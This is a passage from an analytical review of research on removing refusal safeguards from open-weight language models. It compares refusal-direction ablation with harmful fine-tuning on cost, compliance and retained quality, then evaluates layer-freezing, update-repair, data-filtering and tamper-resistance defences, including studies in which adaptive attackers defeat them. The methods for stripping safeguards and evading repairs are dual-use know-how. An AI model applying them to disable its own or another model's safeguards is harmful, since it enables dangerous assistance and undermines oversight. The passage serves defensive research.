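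The results also differed, but they don't establish which method removed more of the safeguard because the studies used different measures and different sets of requests. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals mostly by searching for typical phrases, and found that about 1 percent remained. Arditi and colleagues used a classifier to judge whether each answer was harmful. If a model dodged a question without apologizing, its answer would not count as a refusal in the first study or as harmful in the second.

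Volkov's price for fine-tuning, at most $2.50, is a better baseline because it comes from the same period, applies to models of the same size and covers only compute. It is half the estimate for refusal ablation. Both figures are upper limits, so ablation may still have been cheaper, but by no more than $2.50. Volkov also examined newer methods, including refusal ablation, and gives 30 minutes as the headline time for the larger model. Ordinary fine-tuning took 45 minutes, so the newer methods saved 15 minutes, or about 83 cents at the same hourly rate.

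Even a true 40-fold fall, from $200 to $5, would save only $195. At Volkov's rate, renting GPUs to run the model would cost that much in two and a half days. The same ratio would matter much more if ordinary fine-tuning were expensive, as developers of hardened models are trying to make it.

### Both methods on the same models

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, come closest to the comparison that premise 3 requires. They removed safeguards from the same models with and without knowledge of their internals, and gave every version the same tests. They used Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. To remove safeguards without that knowledge, they fine-tuned each model on 51 harmful requests paired with answers that complied.

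Compliance is the share of about 1,100 dangerous requests, on biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, that a model answers. Knowledge was tested with harmless multiple-choice questions on related science. The option to which the model assigned the highest probability counted as its answer, so that a refusal couldn't hide its knowledge. Another language model rated the quality of the tested model's answers to 100 trivia questions.

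The table gives compliance on the biology requests and the quality ratings, both in percent. "Tuned" means fine-tuned on the 51 harmful examples.

| Model | Compliance, original | Compliance, tuned | Compliance, ablated | Quality, original | Quality, tuned | Quality, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 2 | 58 | 67 | 80 | 58 | 81 |
| Llama, 3B | 3 | 70 | 85 | 89 | 74 | 87 |
| Llama, 8B | 0 | 73 | 98 | 93 | 70 | 92 |
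| Llama 3.3, 70B | 18 | 78 | 99 | 97 | 84 | 98 |
| Llama, 405B | 3 | 80 | – | 97 | 92 | – |
| Qwen, 7B | 43 | 98 | 99 | 93 | 88 | 93 |
| Qwen, 32B | 20 | 95 | 100 | 95 | 88 | 94 |
| Qwen, 72B | 21 | 92 | 98 | 97 | 89 | 97 |

When both methods worked, the ablated model answered at least as many dangerous requests as the fine-tuned one and kept more of its quality. Fine-tuning lowered the quality of the Llama models by 5 to 23 points, with the smallest drop in the largest model. The Qwen models in the table lost 5 to 8 points. No model in the table lost more than 2 points from ablation.

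Neither method changed the models' knowledge much. The Llama model with 8 billion weights answered 73 percent of the multiple-choice biology questions correctly both before any change and after fine-tuning, and 74 percent after ablation. Yet fine-tuning had cut the quality of its written answers by 23 points, so exams can miss serious damage. Both Volkov and Lermen and colleagues relied on exams when they reported that fine-tuning did little harm, so their models may have lost more than the scores suggest.

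Still, removing safeguards without knowledge of the internals can work better than it did with 51 examples. FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the study, says in its summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, that it deliberately kept the datasets small and that broader ones might give different results. Volkov used thousands of examples. More and better training data might preserve the quality of a model's answers, but an attacker would have to obtain that data. The experiment therefore shows that ablation is better than fine-tuning on a small dataset, but it didn't test fine-tuning on a large one.

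Dombrowski and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on examples with only safe answers, many of them refusals, to imitate a developer who weakens the safeguards by accident. After 1,000 such examples, the Llama model with 8 billion weights answered 86 percent of the biology requests, more than it did after fine-tuning on the 51 harmful examples. The effect was much weaker in the smallest Llama model, which answered 26 percent. Refusal ablation needs no harmful example answers, but that is less of an advantage to an attacker if fine-tuning can sometimes work without them too.

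The study gives no prices, but ablation takes less computing than fine-tuning because it involves no training. It was also less reliable on the smallest and largest models. It failed on the smallest Qwen model, where the researchers found no direction they could remove without disturbing harmless answers. That model had little refusal to remove, since it already answered 74 percent of the biology requests. Fine-tuning it on harmful examples lowered the figure to 51 percent.

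They also failed to make a good ablated version of the 405-billion-weight Llama model, although fine-tuning it worked. Their eight GPUs could hold the model only in a compressed form, which their ablation software did not support. The failure was therefore partly due to their equipment and isn't evidence that very large models lack a refusal direction.

### How the safety gap grows with size

The study's main measure combines what a model knows with what it is willing to answer:

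effective dangerous capability = accuracy on the knowledge test × compliance

The safety gap is this figure after removal minus the same figure before. For the smallest Llama model, fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the figure from 0.01 (0.57 × 0.02) to 0.33 (0.57 × 0.58), a gap of 0.32. For the largest, it rose from 0.03 to 0.68, a gap of 0.65. Larger models know more, and fine-tuning also made them more compliant. The gap did not always grow with size, however. The Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion weights had a gap of 0.49, slightly less than the 0.53 of the model with 8 billion, because it already answered 18 percent of the requests before fine-tuning.

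This gap measures the effect of removing safeguards by any method. To isolate what interpretability adds, we can subtract the fine-tuned model's dangerous capability from the ablated model's. The difference is 0.04 for the smallest Llama model, 0.19 for the 8-billion-weight model and 0.17 for the 70-billion-weight model. For the three Qwen models in the table, it is at most 0.05. Compared with fine-tuning on 51 examples, knowing about the refusal direction thus brought a clear gain on the Llama family and almost none on the Qwen family.

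In using this measure, Dombrowski and colleagues assume that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as harmless ones, which they acknowledge may overstate the danger. A model can agree to help and then do the task badly. In an experiment Young cites, an edit of this kind raised compliance with unsafe requests from 0.10 to 0.47, but the score on a set of security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50.

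### Side effects outside refusal

People who promote refusal ablation often describe it as surgical, meaning it removes refusals and changes nothing else. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested this claim on a task unrelated to refusal. The models played the research director of an investment fund. They read a fixed set of analysts' notes and a debate about a company, then predicted whether its share price would rise or fall.

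Fafuła used a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion weights, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion, and a published refusal-ablated version of each. Each model judged 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange five times for each of 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 decisions across the four models. The original models never refused, so Fafuła treats any difference between an original and its edited version as a side effect of the edit.

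The edited models were more optimistic than the originals. They predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. When asked to argue against their own decision, they used fewer words that express uncertainty. Their stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in the Gemma model but rose by 0.109 in the Qwen model, so the side effects on a third model would be hard to predict.

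General incompetence doesn't explain these shifts. All four models always answered in the required format, and the Qwen model followed the detailed instructions equally well before and after the edit. But the edited Gemma model named a specific event that would change its answer in only 85 percent of cases, down from 95. None of the four models could predict the market, and none did better than buying shares and holding them.

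The evidence covers two model families and 18 weeks of a mostly rising market. The same publisher made both edited models, so the side effects may partly reflect that publisher's methods. Fafuła had to discard the first results for the edited Gemma model because the published copy came with an outdated formatting file that garbled the prompt. People who download a modified model can run into faults like this that are unrelated to the edit.

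Fafuła's results count against the claim that ablation is clean. They bear less on premise 3, because the experiment included no fine-tuned models, and fine-tuning may have side effects that are just as large. Some attackers will hardly care about such side effects, because extra optimism about share prices probably does little harm to a model's answers on chemistry. It could matter, though, to someone who lets the model make decisions on its own.

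### Whether the saving matters

Arditi and colleagues concede that their work "marginally lowers the bar" for removing safeguards, but do not believe that it substantially changes the risk of releasing open weights, mainly because people already knew how to remove safeguards by fine-tuning. The prices support this view, since fine-tuning already cost so little that no new method could save an attacker more than a few dollars of compute.

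They also thought that the models of 2024 posed little danger, but warned that this could soon change. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article on terrorist misuse of AI, suggests it has. In a pilot study of 27 models, nine gave accurate and usable instructions for making weapons. As models become more capable, removing their safeguards can do more harm, whatever the method. This makes the refusal direction more important only if it lets people remove safeguards they would otherwise have left in place, or leaves them with a better model than other methods would.

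One reply to Arditi and colleagues is that money matters less than data, skill and retained capability. The saving in data looks small, though. Refusal ablation requires no harmful answers, but fine-tuning has worked with as few as ten examples, and the $200 budget of 2023 already included the cost of generating the answers.

The skill required is harder to judge. Refusal ablation is conceptually simpler than fine-tuning, and Young notes that fully automated software for it is publicly available. Its users needn't know what a refusal direction is. But standard software exists for fine-tuning too, and the comparisons of the two methods all come from researchers who could do both. An experiment with novices would better measure how much the finding reduces the skill needed.

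The strongest evidence that knowing a model's internals helps an attacker concerns how much capability the model retains. In experiments by Dombrowski and colleagues, a Llama model with 70 billion weights lost 13 points of quality after fine-tuning and none after ablation, and the ablated version also answered more of the dangerous requests. An attacker would probably care more about that difference than about saving a few dollars.

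The other reply is that a discovery made once can serve many people who don't understand it. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracked 3,471 original releases of models without safeguards and another 8,164 copies or repackaged versions. A few users were responsible for much of this activity. Volkov reports that a good refusal-free version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, made with refusal ablation, was public 20 days after the original came out.

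However, people can also reuse the results of fine-tuning. Volkov points out that someone who has fine-tuned a model can share the result as a small add-on, which others can instantly attach to their own copies. If 1,000 people use one modified model, a cost of $200 comes to 20 cents each and a cost of $5 to half a cent. The people who download it need no training data and hardly any skill, whichever method its publisher used. Sharing therefore makes the savings in money, data and skill less important.

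It has the opposite effect on the saving in capability, because everyone who downloads a model is affected by how well its capabilities were preserved. Refusal ablation may therefore have improved the quality of the models in circulation more than it increased the number of people able to get one. Counts of published models can't confirm this, since they don't show what publishers would have done without refusal ablation. Many might have fine-tuned the same models instead, with somewhat worse results.

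An attacker may also not need to remove safeguards at all. In the pilot study in *Guardrails Under Test*, about a third of all responses gave real help with an attack, although only two of the 27 models had been deliberately stripped of safeguards. Those two complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. Changing only the stated purpose of a request raised compliance across the models from 17 to 42 percent. Someone who needs a single answer may get it from an unmodified model. A model without safeguards is mainly useful to people who want reliable help over a long period, who are also the most likely to notice a loss of quality.

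The cost of removal matters even less for the largest open models, because the hardware needed to run them is so expensive. The same article mentions an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, which no individual could run at home. An organization that can afford to serve such a model to others can also afford to fine-tune it. It would choose between ablation and fine-tuning based on which leaves the better model, and that is uncertain at this scale. Ablation can degrade the largest models, according to the article, while the quality lost to fine-tuning fell to 5 points in the largest Llama model that Dombrowski and colleagues tested. Knowing the refusal direction may therefore help least with the largest models, which could also do the most harm.

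## Freezing or repairing the layers that carry refusal

Premise 5 is that defenders gain less than attackers from knowing where a model's safeguards are. Researchers have used this knowledge to build several defences, which freeze the important layers during fine-tuning, repair the weights afterwards, or remove damaging examples from the training data. Most of them address the accidental loss of refusals in ordinary fine-tuning.

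### How much ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusal

The size of the accidental loss varies a great deal. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights on Alpaca, a public set of about 50,000 everyday instructions with answers. The share of the model's responses to harmful requests that contained no refusal phrase rose from 3 to 87 percent. GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), and the average rose only from 1.06 to 2.25, so many responses without a refusal phrase must have been fairly mild.

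On a newer Llama 3 model, the same data raised the share of responses without a refusal phrase by only about 3 percentage points. Larger training steps weakened the model's refusals, but they also damaged its ordinary answers so much that Hsu and colleagues thought a typical user would not choose steps that large.

In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) trained four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on school maths problems. The share of unsafe responses to a set of harmful requests rose in all four, by 7 to 23 percentage points.

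A model that has lost its refusals this way can usually still recognize harm. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) reports that after models with 3 and 7 billion weights were fine-tuned, a probe for whether a request was harmful still scored 0.98, while the score of a probe for whether the model would refuse had collapsed. This fits the routing account from Guo and colleagues, and it means that a repair can build on the model's remaining ability to recognize harm.

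### Holding the safety layers fixed

The most direct defence comes from *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, the paper that described a band of middle layers as crucial for telling harmful requests from ordinary ones. Its method, safely partial-parameter fine-tuning or SPPFT, leaves those layers out of the training. In an ordinary training step, each weight changes by the rule

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

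SPPFT sets the gradient to zero in the safety layers and trains the other layers as usual. With a step size of 0.1 and a gradient of 0.2, a weight of 0.50 would become 0.48 in an ordinary layer and stay at 0.50 in a safety layer.

Freezing the safety layers fixes their weights, but their output may still change because fine-tuning alters the earlier layers that supply their input. The later layers also change and may respond differently to what the safety layers add.

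*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* reports that SPPFT preserved much more refusal than full fine-tuning, used less compute and did not hurt task performance. The tests used ordinary instruction data and data with a planted backdoor, but no openly harmful examples.

If the method is dependable, different researchers should find the same band. *Surgery* (2026) compares several studies and describes their results as largely consistent, with early and middle layers mattering most. Li and colleagues, however, could not reproduce the band's edges, and warn that unstable regions may make such constraints unreliable. They also tested a repair method that looks for safety weights inside a LoRA add-on. On a Mistral model, they used ten sets of questions to find ten regions, each containing 20 percent of the add-on's weights. The overlap score was 0.01, which means that at most about a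 twentieth of each region's weights were common to all ten.

### Correcting the update afterwards

Safe LoRA leaves the training alone and corrects the LoRA update when it is finished. It needs no data, only the model's base version (from before post-training) and its chat version, which many developers publish together. For each layer, it works as follows:

1. Subtract the base weights from the chat weights. The result, V = W_chat − W_base, records what post-training changed.
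2. Compute C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries.
3. Multiply the update ΔW by C. This favours the directions that post-training changed most and suppresses the others.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW. If it falls below a threshold, use CΔW in place of ΔW. Otherwise keep ΔW.

Suppose V is a 2 by 2 matrix with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. C is then the same matrix, and multiplying an update by C keeps the first row and sets the second to zero. An update with rows (4, 0) and (3, 0) has a similarity of 16 / (5 × 4) = 0.8 with its corrected version, and an update with rows (3, 0) and (4, 0) has a similarity of 9 / (5 × 3) = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, Safe LoRA would leave the first update unchanged and replace the second with its corrected version, which has rows (3, 0) and (0, 0).

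V includes everything the model learned in post-training, such as how to hold a conversation, so it is only a rough stand-in for safety. But the correction worked well on the Llama 2 model trained on Alpaca. The share of responses without a refusal phrase dropped from 87 to 7 percent, and the harmfulness rating fell from 2.25 to 1.09. The model's score for ordinary conversation rose from 5.06 to 5.62 out of 10.

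Fine-tuning weakened refusal less when Hsu and colleagues trained models to summarize dialogues using only harmless examples. For Llama 2, the repair lowered the share of responses without a refusal phrase from 9.7 to 3.9 percent and slightly improved the summaries. For Llama 3, the share fell only from 7.3 to 7.0 percent, and the summary score dropped by 1.4 points. Llama 3 also needed corrections in more of its layers, about 35 percent compared with 11 percent for Llama 2.

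Other researchers have had weaker results with the method. In *Fine-Grained Safety Neurons with Training-Free Continual Projection*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied it to a Llama 3 model trained on Alpaca, and the share of answers without a refusal phrase fell from 55 to 30 percent. On a version trained on maths, the share fell only from 58 to 57 percent, but GPT-4o rated the answers less harmful, at 2.18 instead of 3.95 on a scale of 1 to 10.

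### Merging back the layers that drifted

SafeMERGE uses the same similarity test to find layers that have moved away from the directions of post-training, but it repairs them differently. The developer first trains a second LoRA add-on on harmful requests paired with safe responses. Djuhera and colleagues tried between 100 and 2,500 such examples and kept the safest result. Wherever a layer of the task add-on fails the test, SafeMERGE blends it with the same layer of the safe one:

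merged update = α × task update + (1 − α) × safe update

With α at 0.7, an entry that is 0.10 in the task update and −0.20 in the safe update becomes 0.07 − 0.06 = 0.01. Layers that pass the test keep their full task update. The developer can reuse the safe add-on for other tasks, and merging requires no further training.

The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses to one set of harmful requests before and after training on maths. "Safety examples" is a simple alternative that mixes safe responses into the training data without locating the layers that carry refusal.

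| Model | Original | After maths training | Safety examples | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 11.3 | 28.3 | 12.5 | 15.1 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2, 7B | 18.2 | 25.3 | 13.7 | 22.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 14.2 | 22.1 | 12.5 | 19.4 | 10.1 |

SafeMERGE barely changed maths performance. The repaired Llama 3.1 model solved 78.5 percent of the problems, compared with 78.2 percent before the repair, and Llama 2's score fell by 0.4 points. Results were similar on medical questions.

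Three of the four repaired models gave fewer unsafe responses than the originals, so the safe add-on must have contributed new safety training as well as undoing the damage. Mixing safety examples into the training data came within 6 points of SafeMERGE on every model and matched it on Llama 2, so much of the benefit did not depend on finding the right layers.

The choice of layers did matter in another test. When Djuhera and colleagues selected layers by how far their weights had moved, instead of by direction, Llama 3.1 solved only 42.1 percent of the maths problems and gave unsafe responses to 17.4 percent of the harmful requests. The task itself may require a large change to a layer.

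*SLDR* (2026) refines this kind of repair by distinguishing layers that increase refusal when strengthened from layers that decrease it. It also applies its correction only under certain conditions, whereas SafeMERGE changes the model permanently.

### Filtering the training data

In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) use a layer that carries refusal to clean the data before training. Their method, LARF, looks for examples that seem harmless and pass filters for toxic text but weaken refusal.

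To choose the layer, they use the same scaling test that finds the edges of the safety band, but change the weights of one layer at a time, by 10 or 20 percent. The "safety-sensitive" layer is the one where this changes the number of unnecessary refusals fastest. They then record the average state after that layer for harmful requests paired with refusals, and for the same requests paired with harmful answers. A training example scores high if its state is more similar to the average for harmful answers than to the average for refusals, and the developer removes the highest-scoring examples.

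The ranking picks out damaging data. Training Llama 3.1 on 1,000 random Alpaca examples raised the share of harmful requests it answered on one benchmark from 3.5 to 18.5 percent, while training it on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples raised the share to 39 percent. The examples that Guo and colleagues selected had done about as much damage as random ones, so the selection method seems to matter. The researchers also repeated the ranking on Llama 3 with the states from each of 21 layers, and using the layer they had located selected the most damaging examples.

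Removing those examples helped less than the ranking might suggest. The table compares LARF with random filtering by the percentage of harmful requests answered after training on each task.

| Model and task | Random filtering | LARF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, code | 28.0 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3, medicine | 29.3 | 28.8 |
| Llama 3, maths | 18.8 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1, code | 14.5 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1, medicine | 11.0 | 10.3 |
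| Llama 3.1, maths | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5, code | 37.5 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5, medicine | 25.8 | 20.5 |

Task performance stayed within a point. The damage is probably spread over many examples, so removing the worst ones leaves most of it. Filtering takes little time, though, and LARF scored Alpaca for Llama 3.1 in half an hour.

### Whether a place that researchers can find is one they can defend

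None of these results covers an attacker who knows about the defence and trains the model on harmful data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, using six safety-trained models from four families (Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Yi), with 7 to 14 billion weights. They weakened each model by fine-tuning it on up to 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. They repeated every run three times, so most of their results are ranges.

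They first checked what the training had damaged. A probe they had fitted to the original model could still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in the weakened model. The probability that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one was between 0.75 and 0.995, depending on the model and layer. But for three of the models, versions that had never had safety training separated the same prompts almost as well. The surviving signal therefore comes mostly from pretraining and is a poor measure of how much of the safeguard is left.

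To find where refusal could recover, Lee and colleagues used a form of activation patching. They ran the original and weakened models on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the weakened model's whole running state with the original's for every token of the prompt and answer, and the later layers continued from there. On Llama-3.1-8B, patching at layer 12 brought back at most 5 percent of refusals. With patching at layer 15, the model refused 77 to 91 percent of harmful requests, and at layer 18 it refused 90 to 93 percent, nearly as many as before it was weakened. States taken from a harmless prompt did not restore refusal.

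The recovery depth is the shallowest tested layer where replacing the state with a healthy one brings refusal to half the level reached by doing so at the last layer. It was layer 15 in these three runs and averaged about layer 17 in a separate set. The layers above it had also changed during training, but they still produced refusals when given a healthy state. This suggests that the important damage lies at or below the recovery depth, and that a defender should protect those layers.

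Lee and colleagues therefore froze the first 18 of the model's 32 layers (layers 0 to 17) and repeated the training on 100 harmful examples. The original model had refused 92 to 96 percent of harmful requests. With the layers frozen, the retrained model refused 0 to 1 percent, no more than it did without the freeze. The other five models, each frozen up to its own recovery depth, refused at most 4 percent.

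This failure occurred even though the frozen layers process a prompt exactly as they did in the original model. Layer 18 receives the same healthy state that restored refusal in the patching experiment, but the layers above it had learned to give harmful answers from that state, which the original training had never required of them. As Lee and colleagues froze more of the model, the total change in the weights fell to 55 percent of its size in unrestricted training, while the average change in each matrix still being trained rose to 157 percent.

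Freezing layers 0 to 17 also raised the recovery depth, from layer 15 to layers 27 and 28. Some increase is automatic, since patching a layer that is identical in both models does nothing, but the depth could have stopped at layer 18, the first unfrozen layer. On the other models, it ended up between two and nine layers above the frozen layers. Freezing only layers 0 to 5, which don't include the original recovery depth, left it at layer 15.

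Lee and colleagues confirmed the move with a check in the opposite direction. They put states from the Llama model retrained with the freeze into the original model at layers 28, 30 and 31, and refusal fell to zero. When the states came from a model fine-tuned on harmless data, refusal remained at 70 to 85 percent.

They also tested SPPFT with the layer bands its developers had published for four models. After training on 100 harmful examples, the models refused 0 to 19 percent of harmful requests, down from over 92 percent. The published band did not do clearly better than a band of the same width higher up in any of the four models. This limits what the original results show but does not contradict them, because they came from ordinary and backdoored data.

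Freezing enough layers can still preserve refusal in some models. When Lee and colleagues trained only one or two layers, four models ended up refusing at most 13 percent of harmful requests, while the two OLMo models refused between 33 and 96 percent.

### Where freezing does work

With fewer harmful examples, freezing the same layers preserved refusal well in some models. The table shows the share of harmful requests refused. The control froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network, to test whether any benefit came from the position of the frozen layers or just from training fewer layers.

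| Model | Harmful examples | Original | No freeze | Freeze to recovery depth | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.92–0.96 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.16–0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.10–0.18 | 0.95–0.98 | 0.30–0.50 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.21–0.52 | 0.01–0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.33–0.60 | 0.26–0.35 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.05–0.13 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.80–0.87 |

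On Llama and OLMo-2-7B, the freeze kept refusal close to its original level and the control did not, so the location clearly helped. The location helped somewhat on Tulu and less on Qwen. On Yi, the control worked almost as well as the freeze, so the result doesn't show whether location mattered. The sixth model, OLMo-2-13B, is left out because five or ten harmful examples didn't reliably weaken its refusal. On Llama, the protection held at ten harmful examples but was gone by 25.

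In a more realistic case, a customer's ordinary training data includes a little harmful material. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples, 5 of them harmful. The model refused at most 10 percent of harmful requests without a freeze and at most 6 percent with the control freeze. It refused 74 to 92 percent with layers 0 to 17 frozen.

The frozen model also learned most of its task. Its error on held-out answers fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56, compared with 1.44 to 1.53 without a freeze. But when 15 percent of the data was harmful, the refusal rate dropped to between 8 and 14 percent, and with 35 percent harmful data it was close to zero. Harmful data included by accident might well stay below these levels, but someone who wants to remove refusals can use more of it.

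### When an answer is neither a refusal nor harmful

All of these figures count explicit refusals, which Lee and colleagues identified by typical phrases. They also ran the answers through Llama Guard, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The two measures differed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers. In 92 percent of these, the answer contained no refusal phrase but Llama Guard classified it as safe.

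The freeze failed to preserve refusal, but it reduced the share of answers rated unsafe. After training on 100 harmful examples, OLMo-2-13B refused almost nothing with or without the freeze. Llama Guard rated 89 to 95 percent of its answers unsafe without the freeze and 23 to 63 percent with it. The drop was much smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, from at least 94 percent to about 90 percent. The control freeze produced almost none of this improvement.

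Across the six models, the share of answers that were safe but not refusals rose from 7 to 30 percent with the freeze. Nearly all of these answers were fluent, and two thirds included a legal or ethical warning. Asked to teach people to bully others online, one model replied that "it's best to be respectful and kind". Freezing preserved some caution that counting refusal phrases does not detect, as Safe LoRA seems to have done in the maths test by Han and colleagues. Most answers from five of the six models were still harmful, however.

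### Repair under the same test, and five checks

Lee and colleagues also tried a repair that removes the strongest components of the update after training. It restored refusal to between 76 and 100 percent on four models. But ordinary variations in the training considerably weakened the repair on Llama-3.1-8B, and it failed completely against an attacker who knew about it. Hsu and colleagues had warned that attackers might similarly adapt to Safe LoRA because its workings are public.

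From these failures, Lee and colleagues derive five checks for any defence that relies on localization:

1. *Tell the attacker about it.* Both the freeze and the repair allowed refusal to fall to zero once the attacker knew about them.
2. *Report the range over which it works.* The freeze on Llama-3.1-8B looks excellent at five harmful examples and useless at 100, so either figure alone would mislead.
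3. *Test harmless requests too.* Adding the refusal direction back into a damaged Qwen model restored refusal of harmful requests to 98 percent, but the model then also refused 66 percent of plainly harmless ones. The original had refused none of those.
4. *Compare it with a matched control.* After ordinary harmful fine-tuning, a correction modelled on Safe LoRA brought refusal back to between 80 and 96 percent. Simply shrinking the update to the same size, without changing its direction, achieved 28 to 78 percent. Against two attacks designed to beat the other repair, shrinking did just as well as the correction.
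5. *Give the defender something to observe.* A detector for updates that the repair would fail to fix caught only 3 of 14, at a setting that allowed 5 percent false alarms. Most of those it missed came from ordinary harmful fine-tuning, not from an attempt to hide.

The fourth check is the most relevant to localization because a repair may succeed for reasons that have little to do with the part of the model it targets. Here, the strongest correction shrank the update to only 8 to 17 percent of its original size, which would probably also remove much of what an honest customer had trained the model to do.

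The study covers one kind of training, one source of harmful data and models of at most 14 billion weights. Lee and colleagues used only Llama-3.1-8B to measure how the recovery depth changes with the size of the freeze. These limits do not weaken the main negative result much, because one successful attack is enough to show that a defence can fail.

### Accidents and deliberate removal

Localization helps more against accidental loss of safeguards than against deliberate removal, for two reasons. A deliberate attacker can exceed the range in which a freeze works, and all of these methods depend on the cooperation of whoever does the training. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers can freeze layers, filter the data or correct the update, and so can an honest developer who has downloaded a model. But nobody can make a person who wants a model without safeguards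 use SPPFT, or stop them from undoing a repair. These defences would therefore offer no protection against deliberate removal of safeguards from an open-weight model, even if they passed all five checks.

In the relocation study, Lee and colleagues froze the layers that seemed to matter for refusal, but ordinary fine-tuning still removed refusal by changing the remaining layers. The fine-tuning required no knowledge of which layers carried refusal, either before or after the freeze. Published findings about a model's safety layers are therefore of little use to someone who can fine-tune it.

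This counts against premise 5 for findings about layers, which give honest developers a modest way to limit accidents and give attackers almost nothing they don't already have. The refusal direction is more useful to attackers, because in tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, Llama models gave better answers after refusal ablation than after fine-tuning. Defenders have no equally good use for the direction so far. In the one repair that wrote it back into damaged models, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate recovered to at most 37 percent, and Qwen began refusing harmless requests.

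## Safeguards built to survive changes to the weights

Some defences make the whole model harder to retrain, spread refusal out so that a single edit can't remove it, or leave dangerous knowledge out from the start. Unlike layer freezing, they don't protect one particular part of the model. Developers apply these defences before release, so they don't depend on the cooperation of people who download the model.

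### Rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, trained models against simulated tampering. Their method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and repeats three steps:

1. Make a temporary copy of the model and fine-tune it on harmful material, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how harmful the copy has become.
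3. Change the original so that a copy trained in the same way would come out less harmful, while keeping its behaviour on ordinary text.

The training therefore minimizes

a × (harm after the simulated attack) + b × (loss of ordinary ability)

where a and b set the balance between the two aims. The way of measuring harm turned out to be important. Earlier work had tried to make the attacker's training error as large as possible, but models trained like this produced a huge error in the first few steps of an attack and a low one afterwards. To suppress dangerous knowledge, TAR instead rewards a copy that stays uncertain and spreads its predictions over many words. This eventually worked for the whole length of the simulated attacks.

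Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, using multiple-choice questions about biosecurity on which guessing scores 25 percent. The original model scored 70.5 percent and the TAR version 28.1 percent. They then fine-tuned the TAR version in 26 different ways, by default for 500 steps, and its average score rose only to 35.2 percent. Models in which the knowledge had been suppressed by four other methods scored between 61 and 66 percent after fine-tuning.

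TAR lowered accuracy on unrelated exam subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points across models protected for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at keeping knowledge suppressed. After five kinds of fine-tuning, the model with protected refusals gave harmful answers to 63.9 percent of test prompts, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary model. Before any attack, its conversation score was 6.3 out of 10, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model.

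### Making harmful training backfire

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents SEAM, which lets an attacker train the model but makes the training ruin it. In an ordinary model, the gradients for harmful and harmless examples overlap enough that an attacker can train it to give harmful answers without making its other answers worse. SEAM trains the model until the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, so that each step towards harmful answers also makes its ordinary answers worse.

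In a made-up model with two weights, the gradient for ordinary text might be (1, 0). If the gradient for harmful text is (0.8, 0.6), a training step of size 0.1 on harmful text changes the weights by (−0.08, −0.06), and the error on ordinary text falls by about 0.08. If SEAM has turned the harmful gradient to (−0.8, 0.6), the same step changes the weights by (0.08, −0.06), and the error on ordinary text rises by about 0.08. SEAM also raises the model's starting error on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more of these damaging steps.

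Before any attack, SEAM lowered a Llama 2 model's average score on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6 to 50.8 percent, and the model could still learn ordinary tasks. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful examples. The model stayed mostly harmless after gentle training, but the most aggressive training pushed its average on the general tests below 30 percent, close to guessing on some of them, and made its answers uninformative.

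Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10 percent while its general score stays above 30, and they report that none of their main attacks met both conditions. In a separate test on kinds of harm that SEAM had not trained on, however, the mildest attack produced a harmfulness score of 11.7 percent with general ability almost intact, though this was still well below the undefended model's 27.1 percent. They also tried a few attacks adapted to the defence, but leave open how SEAM would fare against an attacker who works to preserve the model's abilities during training.

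### Removing harmful representations at every depth

Representation Noising, or RepNoise, tries to leave an attacker's training with nothing to build on. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, start from the same observation as the routing account, that safety training leaves harmful abilities in place and merely routes around them. Their training minimizes

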